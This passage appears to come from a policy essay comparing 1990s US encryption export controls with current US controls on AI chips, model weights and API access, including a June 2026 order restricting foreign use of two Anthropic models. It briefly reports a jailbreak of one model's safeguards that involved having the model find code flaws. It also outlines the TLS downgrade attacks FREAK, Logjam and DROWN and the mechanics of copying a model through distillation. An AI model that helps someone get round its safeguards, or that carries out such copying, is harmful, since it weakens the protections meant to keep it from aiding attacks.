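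The table also shows why the government could not simply keep raising the limit. Going from 56 bits to 128 doubles the number of possible keys 72 times. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, it would take 108 years before a machine at Deep Crack's price could search 128-bit keys in nine days. Diffie and Landau note that very strong systems seemed to cost no more to build or run than weaker ones. Once customers abroad expected 128 bits, a limit of 56 or 64 looked pointless to them.

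Even 40-bit encryption was a serious nuisance to an agency that collected messages in bulk. A machine as fast as Deep Crack would find a 40-bit key in six seconds on average, so it could decrypt about 14,400 messages a day. That is enough to read one suspect's mail, but far too few to sift a country's telephone and data traffic. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to check whether a message is worth recording, and it can't do so if the message is encrypted. The agency can record all the encrypted messages and break them later if only a few people use encryption, but it runs out of storage if many do, even with short keys.

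The agencies benefited most when people used no encryption, so the red tape and uncertainty that led some companies to leave it out of their products may have helped the agencies more than the 40-bit limit did.

### What the surveys of foreign products counted

The two sides argued repeatedly about how much encryption foreigners could buy outside the United States. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began counting products in 1993 and presented its results to Congress. By December 1997 it had identified 656 foreign products from 29 countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a report for George Washington University, raised the total to 805 products from 35 countries and counted 512 foreign companies that made or distributed such products.

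Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. Two of the five authors worked for the research division of Network Associates, an American company that sold security software.

The researchers posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists that cryptographers used, and searched trade magazines and buyers' guides. Most of the new information came from web searches. In three weeks they found 149 products that were missing from the 1997 list. At least 167 of the 805 products used ciphers that support longer keys than DES. The most common of these ciphers was Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys.

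The total is solid evidence that foreign suppliers existed, but weak evidence of how many people used their products. A free program with a few dozen users and an Israeli firewall from a range with 77,000 installations each counted as one product. Four-fifths of the listed products had no confirmed cipher stronger than DES, which Deep Crack had just broken. Some of the apparent growth also came from more thorough searching. Mexico's count rose from one product to six because the researchers discovered a company that had existed since 1996.

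Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average, based on those that Network Associates' laboratory had bought or downloaded over the years. The Commerce Department's *Encryption* chapter claims that American encryption was better overall. Neither source gives test results. The chapter points out that few if any customers checked the quality of the encryption before buying, and that they chose by price, features and advertised strength instead. A foreign company could therefore win a sale by advertising 128-bit encryption, even if its program was badly written.

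The individual cases in the survey are more persuasive than the total. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a report by government advisers that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold a program that routed traffic from weak, export-grade American browsers through its own 128-bit encryption, so a bank's customers could get strong protection without changing browsers.

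These products served businesses that knew they needed security and would pay for it. They did much less for people who had never thought about encryption, and the controls continued to determine what encryption most of those people had.

### What did the controls cost American companies?

The best-known estimate of lost sales is the Economic Strategy Institute's 1998 projection of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. Kehl and colleagues cite this estimate without naming a funder. The institute also concluded that the controls had "no discernible impact on national security", but even a large impact would have been hard to discern without access to classified material.

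The estimate works out at $7 billion to $19 billion in lost business a year. In the 1998 fiscal year, the Commerce Department approved 1,575 encryption licences covering exports worth about $2 billion. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the licence total leaves out products that needed no individual licence, and a customer who rejected an American product for its weak encryption might have bought a whole computer system elsewhere. Still, by this estimate the lost business was several times larger than the business officials were licensing.

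The National Research Council warned in 1996 that ending the controls would not ensure foreign sales, partly because customers take time to fit new products into their existing systems. The Commerce Department went further and said that American dominance of the market did not appear to be seriously threatened.

The department refused only 13 applications that year and returned another 165 without acting on them. Those numbers understate the controls' effect because they exclude companies that weakened their products to avoid a refusal or never applied.

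How companies lost business is clearer than how much they lost. Encryption made up at most a tenth of revenue at the German firm Brokat, but it got the company into banks, which then bought its other software. The government advisers who described Brokat also reported that foreign customers often heard, sometimes from their own governments, that every American encryption product had a back door for US officials. This was false, but Washington's promotion of key recovery made it easy to believe. Utimaco, another German firm, promised on its website that no national key-deposit rules could endanger its products.

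Some American companies responded by buying foreign encryption firms and keeping their staff abroad, so they could ship strong products from countries with looser rules. This reduced the companies' losses but also moved skilled work and new products outside the control of American licensing officials.

### Buying time

Intelligence officials never expected to stop the spread of encryption permanently, so delay may be the fairest test of the controls. Netscape was selling a 128-bit browser to Americans by 1996, but the general public abroad had to wait for the January 2000 rule. That suggests a delay of about four years for one important product. Bank customers waited less, because in May 1997 the government announced that it would let banks distribute home-banking software with keys of any length.

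Diffie and Landau give a much longer figure, writing that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of encryption, and that the policy succeeded for forty of them. This is too generous to the policy. By their own account, the market for encryption in the decades after the war was almost entirely military, and few foreign customers wanted products that American companies could not export. The controls therefore had little demand to suppress. They faced their first serious test when businesses and computer users began to want encryption, and they lasted roughly a decade after that.

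The government briefly looked as if it might get more time. In December 1998, in what Diffie and Landau call a coup, it persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only up to 64 bits, which implied controls on anything stronger.

A report for the European Parliament in April 1999 described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite links and other major communication channels. Many Europeans concluded that the United States was using the eavesdropping that the controls protected to spy on their companies, and their governments lost interest in helping to keep encryption weak. In June 2000 the European Union ended encryption export controls among its members and close partners, and the United States followed with similar changes in July.

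The controls gave the agencies extra years, but the administration promoted key escrow for much of the 1990s, and that failed. Bernstein quotes a 2010 presentation from GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, that describes an aggressive NSA effort over the previous decade to break widely used internet encryption. According to the presentation, the agencies could now exploit vast amounts of encrypted data that they had been throwing away. If this is accurate, encryption defeated a good deal of bulk collection for years after the controls ended. That would support the officials who had warned about the loss, and it would suggest that the extra time had not left the agencies ready. But the evidence is one internal presentation, and GCHQ had an interest in making its new abilities sound impressive.

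Other evidence suggests that the agencies coped. In the summer of 2001, more than a year after the main relaxation, intercepted terrorist communications led them to expect a major attack. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption contributed to the failure to prevent it. They add that the agencies seem to learn more about terrorists from traffic analysis, the study of who contacts whom, when and from where, than from the content of messages. Most encryption does not hide this traffic data.

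The government also kept the part of the controls that mattered most to its foreign intelligence work. The 2000 rule did not extend its easy treatment of retail software to products designed to protect large communications networks. Diffie and Landau note that national communication systems are the main target of American communications intelligence.

### The weak modes that stayed behind

The controls did some of their damage long after the government relaxed them. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s a server had to work with both strong American browsers and weak exported ones, so programmers added deliberately weak "export" options to SSL. After 2000 nobody needed the weak options, but many servers and devices still supported them. Hardly anyone noticed, because a normal browser and server would always use a stronger one.

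The FREAK attack ("Factoring attack on RSA-EXPORT Keys"), which researchers announced in March 2015, relied on these leftovers to force browsers back onto 512-bit export keys. An attacker who could interfere with the connection, for example on a public wireless network, changed the browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade encryption. The server then sent a 512-bit RSA key. Browsers with the bug accepted this key even though they had asked for a stronger one, so the attacker only had to factor a 512-bit number. According to a press account that Kehl and colleagues quote, the flaw exposed traffic between Android or Apple devices and hundreds of thousands or millions of websites.

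Logjam followed in May 2015. It attacked connections that used the 1976 Diffie-Hellman key exchange instead of RSA, and similarly forced them down to 512-bit numbers. The weakness was in TLS itself, the successor to SSL, so even a browser that implemented it correctly could end up with a weak key.

DROWN, an attack published in 2016, could break connections that had never used export encryption. It exploited servers that still accepted SSL version 2, an obsolete protocol with 40-bit export ciphers. An attacker recorded a modern, strongly encrypted connection, then sent altered pieces of it over SSL version 2 to a server that used the same RSA key. By breaking the 40-bit encryption on the replies, the attacker could gradually work out the secret that protected the modern connection. Users could not protect themselves by updating their browsers, because the fault was entirely on the server's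 side.

Kehl and colleagues call the FREAK and Logjam vulnerabilities a direct result of splitting products into domestic and export grades. The export rules created the weak encryption options, but software makers could have deleted them and instead left them in place for 15 years. FREAK also needed an unrelated programming mistake. Kehl and colleagues describe what an attacker could do but report no actual thefts. The harm they establish is years of exposure and a large repair job, in products whose users had mostly never heard of the 40-bit compromise.

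### Did ending the controls feed mass surveillance?

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, argued in a 2024 talk at a security conference that the legacy of the fight over the controls "was to trade privacy for encryption" and to begin an age of mass surveillance by companies. Without strong encryption, she said, online commerce and the huge corporate databases that came with it could not have grown as they did. Almost everyone else who writes about this history treats the end of the controls as a victory for privacy.

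Bernstein replied to her on the cr.yp.to blog that October, pointing out that online commerce boomed while the controls were in force. Amazon's revenue rose from $15.75 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, when nearly all secure connections still used export-grade keys. Customers bought from Amazon because it was convenient and cheap, and thieves had easier ways to break into computers than factoring 512-bit numbers.

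Credit agencies and marketing firms were already building computer files on Americans by the 1960s. Facebook, whose business depends on surveillance, reached half a billion users without encrypting their connections, so it is hard to see how strong encryption made its rise possible.

Bernstein also rejects the charge that campaigners saw the government as the only threat. The first brief in his lawsuit, in 1995, warned that people would have to reveal their private associations to "high-tech criminals" as well as to officials.

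Bernstein has the stronger argument. His sales figures show that online shopping could take off with weak encryption, though they can't show that it would have kept growing for another twenty years as the computing time needed to break a 512-bit key fell to a few hours. He answers that businesses put up with a great deal of insecurity, citing the 2024 ransomware attack that disrupted American health services without driving anyone off the internet.

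Whittaker's argument about the companies' motives is stronger. One of her sources, a 2016 thesis by Karina Rider, quotes a Microsoft lawyer who told Congress in 1997 that the industry could help law enforcement and national security because it sold American products in such large volumes. Some of the companies were offering to cooperate with surveillance while seeking the freedom to sell strong encryption. Bernstein accepts this, but replies that companies would have sold encryption and cooperated with surveillance anyway, since both made money. American telegraph companies were secretly giving the NSA copies of telegrams decades before anyone sold encryption to the public.

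Bernstein's figures for Amazon are also evidence against a claim made by some of his allies. Kehl and colleagues credit the end of the controls with a significant role in "jumpstarting" the internet economy, but that economy was growing very fast before the controls ended.

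## What has the United States restricted in AI, and by what legal means?

The United States began controlling AI in October 2022 with restrictions on chips, which fit easily within export law. By June 2026 officials were applying the same law to a chatbot service, even though it was hardly suited to one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed nearly all of these controls through regulations and private letters under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

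### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022 BIS released a rule that required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says one aim was to strangle China's AI and supercomputing industries. According to CSIS, the rule covered civilian buyers because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes its best commercial AI available to its armed forces, so American sanctions can't effectively target the military alone.

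BIS used two measurements to decide which chips needed a licence. One was processing power, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length gives a similar score whichever length the manufacturer advertises. BIS now calls this score total processing performance, or TPP. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992 was above the limit of 4,800.

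The other measurement was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and the limit was 600 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits. Developers train each large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, so officials expected slow connections to make a chip much less useful for this work.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with slower connections. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes other weaknesses in the rule. Manufacturers could understate the connection speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later. Buyers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this was inefficient.

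BIS revised the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule dropped the connection-speed criterion, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, however slowly it exchanged data with other chips. BIS also began to measure performance density, which is roughly a chip's TPP divided by its area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Without this measure, a manufacturer could avoid the licence requirement by splitting a powerful processor into several small ones, each below 4,800, and selling them in one package.

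Sellers of some chips just below the new limits had to notify BIS before exporting them. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been routing purchases through other places.

Software companies built encryption products to exactly the permitted 40-bit strength, much as Nvidia later built chips to the limits set for them. But the 1992 encryption agreement had no provision for changing the limit, while BIS rewrote the chip rule within about a year.

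Under the "foreign direct product rule", American export law also covers some goods that companies make abroad with American technology. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and the rule lets BIS require a licence for a chip that has never been in the United States. Officials in the 1990s had no such power over a German company that wrote its own encryption program.

The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials treat applications. Until January 2026, they reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would normally refuse. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced he would allow shipments of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips. The H200 has a TPP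 of about 16,000, more than three times the 2023 limit. The chips had to go through the United States for laboratory testing and were expected to incur a 25 per cent tariff on entry, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a worldwide system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for most countries.

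Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Customers in 18 close allies could buy unlimited quantities of chips. China and the other countries under an American arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 49,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and its government could get up to twice that by making security commitments to Washington. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception for small orders, which let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

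The rule also added model weights to the Commerce list, under the classification number 4E091. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), this covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand of them running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about 290 days to reach the threshold, so the control affected only the largest developers.

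Sending such weights anywhere abroad required a licence or an exception, and officials would normally refuse a licence for destinations outside the 18 allies. BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on controlled American chips.

Training compute, like key length, was an attractive measure because officials could write it down as a number and companies could check it before they exported anything. But compute is a much rougher guide to a model's abilities than key length is to the strength of encryption, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations.

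The rule did not cover open-weight models. An American company could publish a model's weights for anyone to download, but it would need a licence to send the same file privately to a customer in Brazil. This looks as odd as the 1990s rule that let people export encryption code in a book but not on a disk. The practical reason, according to Reddie, is that nobody can contain a model after its developer has published it.

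Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But BIS left the text, including the control on weights, in the regulations for another 18 months, so companies could not be sure which parts still reflected official policy.

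### The letter of 12 June 2026

The government has not published the letter that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so much of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic, which received it. Anthropic reported that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, cited national security authorities and gave no specifics about the government's concern. Hoefer identifies BIS as the sender.

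CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, Hoefer writes, it could not reliably screen its users by nationality. An online service can usually tell which country a customer is connecting from, but the rule also covers foreigners living in the United States, and location does not distinguish a Canadian in Ohio from an American there. Reddie suggests that shutting off access may also have served a political purpose, though he offers no evidence of one.

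People disagree about why the government acted. According to Reddie, an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) in Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials, who worried that it could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It says that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak.

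Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but others played it down too. Hoefer reports that at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research rather than a jailbreak, and that a group of cybersecurity experts urged the government to reverse its decision. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it through distillation. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

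A ban on foreign users makes more sense as a response to copying by a Chinese group than as a response to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as well. But fear of one Chinese group does not explain why officials also barred all Canadians and Britons. They may have used export law, which restricts foreigners, because it was the legal tool they had. These arguments are too weak to settle which account is right.

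On 26 June the government eased the licence requirement. Reddie, citing a report in Semafor, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "a license will no longer be required" to give certain users access to Mythos 5. The exemption covered organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reddie describes the organisations as major American firms and government agencies. They needed an exemption because they employ foreign nationals, as Anthropic does.

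In June, Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5 but did not lift it, since every foreign national outside the listed groups still needed a licence. His wording suggests that the original order was an is-informed letter, because it treats the restriction as a licence requirement on one company's products. The passages that Reddie quotes do not mention Fable 5, which returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

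The June letter is the first export control that BIS is known to have enforced against an AI model. An earlier control, 4E091, had covered model weights since January 2025, but BIS never enforced it. The letter also went further than 4E091, since it restricted people who only wanted to use a model and would never receive its weights. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter an "escalation", which is more accurate than calling it the first American export control on an AI model.

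Hoefer thinks the most important open question is how the government decides that a model needs controlling. It could restrict only models that let an adversary do something other available models don't, which is the test Anthropic's defence relies on. Or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if other available models have the same capability. Hoefer sees merit in this approach too, because waiting for proof that a capability is new may mean acting after it has spread. He also notes that this approach is easier to administer, since officials do not have to know what every other model can do.

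The Clinton administration faced a similar choice in 1996. It decided that it could restrict exports even if comparable products were available abroad, and it published that decision in an order that exporters could read. In June 2026, nobody outside the government could tell which test officials had applied. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates leading models before release, but Hoefer points out that the government has published no standard for how the center's findings lead to restrictions.

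### Rented chips and the November rule

Guidance issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that suppliers needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated, so they could not avoid the controls by taking delivery in another country (Wise, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on the same chips in data centres owned by others. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began to provide computing for customers in China.

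BIS's advice had encouraged people to think this was legal. BIS had said that the EAR did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This position dates back nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill had not become law by November.

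BIS went ahead without it, announcing a new rule on 15 November that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this description as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

The rule attaches conditions to the chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will use their chips to give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s and lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the 22 embargoed countries. Operators can't stay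 below the threshold by splitting work between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share workloads.

This limit is low enough to affect customers who are far from training a leading model. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to do the 10²⁶ operations that brought a model under the old weights control. The limit is also less than half the amount that the Diffusion Rule let a customer buy each year as a small order.

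The conditions still apply after the chips are exported. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs permission, even though the chips haven't moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the conditions cover chips companies had already installed. BIS gave operators already serving such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

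Exporters also have to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping, or BIS may presume that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. An exemption lets online retailers and social media companies use the chips for systems that only recommend products or content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

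The rule can also restrict access to models. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters may need a licence even for a data centre customer that is not Chinese, if it trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same interpretation. So a European company that serves its model from rented chips in Singapore may have to track how much of that computing goes to customers in China.

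To limit smuggling, BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. Most accounts list only these five countries. Holland & Knight alone adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. The difference may arise because the 2023 rule already required licences for a group of countries that included the Emirates.

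More controversially, BIS claimed that some of this renting had been illegal since 2023. That year's rule restricted exports "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this always included chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing, and it advised companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. BIS's reading has some logic, since a supplier that buys chips to serve a single Chinese tenant is arguably buying them for that tenant. But companies had good reason to read the rule more narrowly, given BIS's advice on cloud computing and its support for a bill to close the gap. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about these earlier arrangements contestable.

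The November rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091 and its extension to weights trained abroad. BIS therefore no longer has a rule written for the weights of the most powerful closed models, though it has detailed rules for renting out 750 chips. The November rule, three weeks old in early December, is an interim final rule. It took effect immediately, but BIS may revise it after reading public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

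### What counts as exporting a model?

The rules treat a foreign customer very differently depending on how it gets access to American AI. The table shows how they applied to an AI company in Shanghai in early December 2026.

| What the company does | What crosses the American border | Specific export control |
|---|---|---|
| Buys H200 chips | Chips, or nothing if a foreign factory ships them directly | Licence required, with case-by-case review |
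| Rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Nothing at the time of rental | Licence required |
| Rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | Its data and the results | Apparently none under the November rule |
| Receives the weights of a closed American model | A file | None since the repeal of 4E091 |
| Downloads published weights | A file | None |
| Uses an American model through an API | Questions and answers | No general rule, but BIS may send the provider a letter |

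API access is hard to classify because the Export Administration Regulations cover exports of items, and when someone in Nairobi queries a model on a server in Virginia, the model's weights stay on that server. Even if the Bureau of Industry and Security had enforced 4E091, its control on exporting model weights, it is hard to see how the control would have applied to API access.

The server computes for the person in Nairobi, but BIS advised that providing cloud computing is not an export. The answer crosses the border, and sending it could break the existing rules if it contained controlled technical information, such as an unpublished design for missile parts. But the June letter covered every answer the two models could give, including recipes and homework help.

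The deemed-export rule fits Anthropic's employees better than its customers. A foreign engineer at the company may read unpublished source code or learn how its researchers trained the model, which is the kind of knowledge the rule exists to protect, but a customer typing questions sees neither. Reddie notes that if access to a model were treated like access to technical knowledge, an export could occur even when the model and the user are both in the United States. He considers it debatable whether existing law supports this.

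Officials want to restrict what a model enables someone to do, but the EAR have no settled way of treating such a capability as an item. BIS avoided this difficulty in its November rule by continuing to control a physical object, the chip, after export. That approach can't easily reach a model that runs in Virginia, because its chips never left the country.

Congress could remove much of the doubt. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote use, and American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes another bill, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act, that would let BIS control exports of certain AI systems. The bills also make BIS's legal position more awkward, because a company challenging its actions could argue that BIS wouldn't need new powers if it already had them. The government could reply that the 2018 statute gives it a lot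 of flexibility and that Congress often passes laws to confirm powers that agencies already claim. No court had settled the point by early December, and the First Amendment raises separate questions.

The Clinton administration defined when posting an encryption program on the internet counted as an export. Programmers objected to the definition, but they knew what it was and could challenge it in court. Companies that offer AI models over an API still have no equivalent definition.

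## Are AI models and chips as hard to contain as encryption software was?

Published model weights are about as hard to contain as encryption software was in the 1990s. Chips are far easier to control, because few companies can make them and they have to be physically shipped. An American company can also keep its model weights private and decide who uses its API, but that won't stop a foreign rival from training a similar model.

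| | Encryption software | AI chips | Closed weights | Open weights | API access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making it | One skilled programmer's time | Tens of billions of dollars for a leading factory | Billions of dollars of chips for the largest training runs | As for closed weights, but free to download | The cost of the model, plus computing for every answer |
| Physical inputs | A personal computer | Highly specialised machines, memory and materials | Thousands of AI chips | Thousands of chips to train, far fewer to run | Data centres full of chips |
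| Capable makers | Hundreds of companies | A handful | A small number, mostly American | Several, with the leading ones in China | Anyone with a good model and enough chips |
| Copying | Takes seconds | Requires a comparable factory | Easy for someone who gets the file | Easy for anyone | Users can copy answers but not weights |
| Independent invention | Easy from published designs | Takes years | Feasible for a company with enough chips | Feasible, with published models as a head start | Rivals can offer a similar service |
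| Cutting off use later | Impossible | Supplier can withhold new chips, but old ones still work | Possible until someone takes a copy | Impossible | Possible within hours |

### One programmer and 100,000 chips

Phil Zimmermann needed no laboratory or special equipment to write PGP, and its source code fitted in a book. Foster notes in *The Gutenberg Loophole* that MIT Press printed the book in a font designed for scanning, which made the program easy to rebuild abroad.

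The largest AI models need vastly more equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, had published estimates of up to about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for a single training run by September 2025, and companies may well have used more since. The time a run takes is the number of operations divided by the number of chips and by how many useful operations each does per second. Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴, roughly what an H100 does at 40 per cent of its top speed. Then 100,000 chips would take

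5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

The same run would take about 53 years with 750 chips, roughly the most that a Chinese company can rent abroad without triggering the November rule. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, not including buildings or electricity. A government can track purchases on that scale, but it could not have tracked everyone who owned a computer and could write an encryption program.

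These figures overstate the barrier in one way, because a company can train a useful model without matching the largest run in the world. ChinaTalk (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a twenty-fifth of the world's largest. A run of that size would take about 116 days on 5,000 chips, or a little over two years on 750, which is slow but not absurd. But the calculation covers only the final run, and developers also need chips for the experiments they run to work out how to train the model.

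### Why so few companies can make the chips

Nvidia designs AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and Samsung and Intel are its only close competitors. These companies use light to print circuits on silicon, and finer circuits generally require shorter wavelengths. The best printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which they make by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin every second. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines.

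AI chips also need very fast memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. A government that wants to limit the supply of AI chips can therefore focus on a few companies, most of them in countries friendly to the United States.

China can make some advanced chips without ASML's best machines. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives the example of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone that the company built despite American controls on 5G technology. Chinese factories can print finer circuits with older machines by exposing the silicon several times, but this is slower and causes more defects.

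Defects matter more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are much bigger. In a simple model, the share of chips without a defect is e^(−DA), where D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. If D is 0.3, about 74 per cent of 1-square-centimetre phone chips will have no defects, compared with 9 per cent of 8-square-centimetre AI chips. Manufacturers can still use many damaged chips by switching off the faulty parts, so the real difference is smaller. Even so, a factory that makes good phone chips may struggle to supply a large AI data centre.

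An article in Just Security says that controls on advanced chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Both can be true because a shortage of chips doesn't stop a developer from finding better ways to use the chips it has.

### Getting more out of fewer chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a competitive open-weight model much more cheaply than its American rivals. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and synthetic (computer-generated) training data rather than to better chips. But it accepts that the controls seem to have limited how much computing power Chinese companies have.

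Better methods can greatly shorten the time in the worked example. If researchers could get the same model with a tenth of the operations, 750 chips would need about five years instead of 53, and with a hundredth, about six months. Encryption had no equivalent, because writing a strong program never took much computing.

How much this undermines chip controls depends on what officials want from them. If they want to keep China from ever having a model that can find serious flaws in software, more efficient training is a major problem, because the number of chips needed to reach any fixed level of ability keeps falling. If they want the United States to stay ahead, it matters less, because American developers can use most of the same methods, especially published ones, on many more chips.

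Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, also saves computing. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. If the developer's own model uses 100 billion parameters per token, one pass through the answers takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which 750 chips could do in about half an hour.

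That half hour doesn't include building the model that learns from the answers. The developer must already have a capable one, so distillation replaces only part of the original training. The copy also improves mainly on the kinds of question the developer asked. But a company that has most of what it needs can avoid a lot of research this way.

It is hard for a provider to stop distillation, in which another developer trains a model on the answers of the provider's model. A thousand accounts asking a thousand questions each could collect a million answers, and each might look like an ordinary busy customer. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* claims that DeepSeek used OpenAI's o1 model in training. After Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested possible sanctions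 over distillation, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some officials also suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying. Restrictions might deter future copying, but they can't remove abilities a model has already learned.

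### Closed weights, until someone copies them

Export controls on encryption forced companies to withhold products they wanted to sell. Leading American AI companies already want to keep their models' weights private, because anyone who had the weights could compete with them. A control on exporting closed weights therefore requires little that the companies wouldn't do anyway, and whether it works depends largely on how well they guard the weights.

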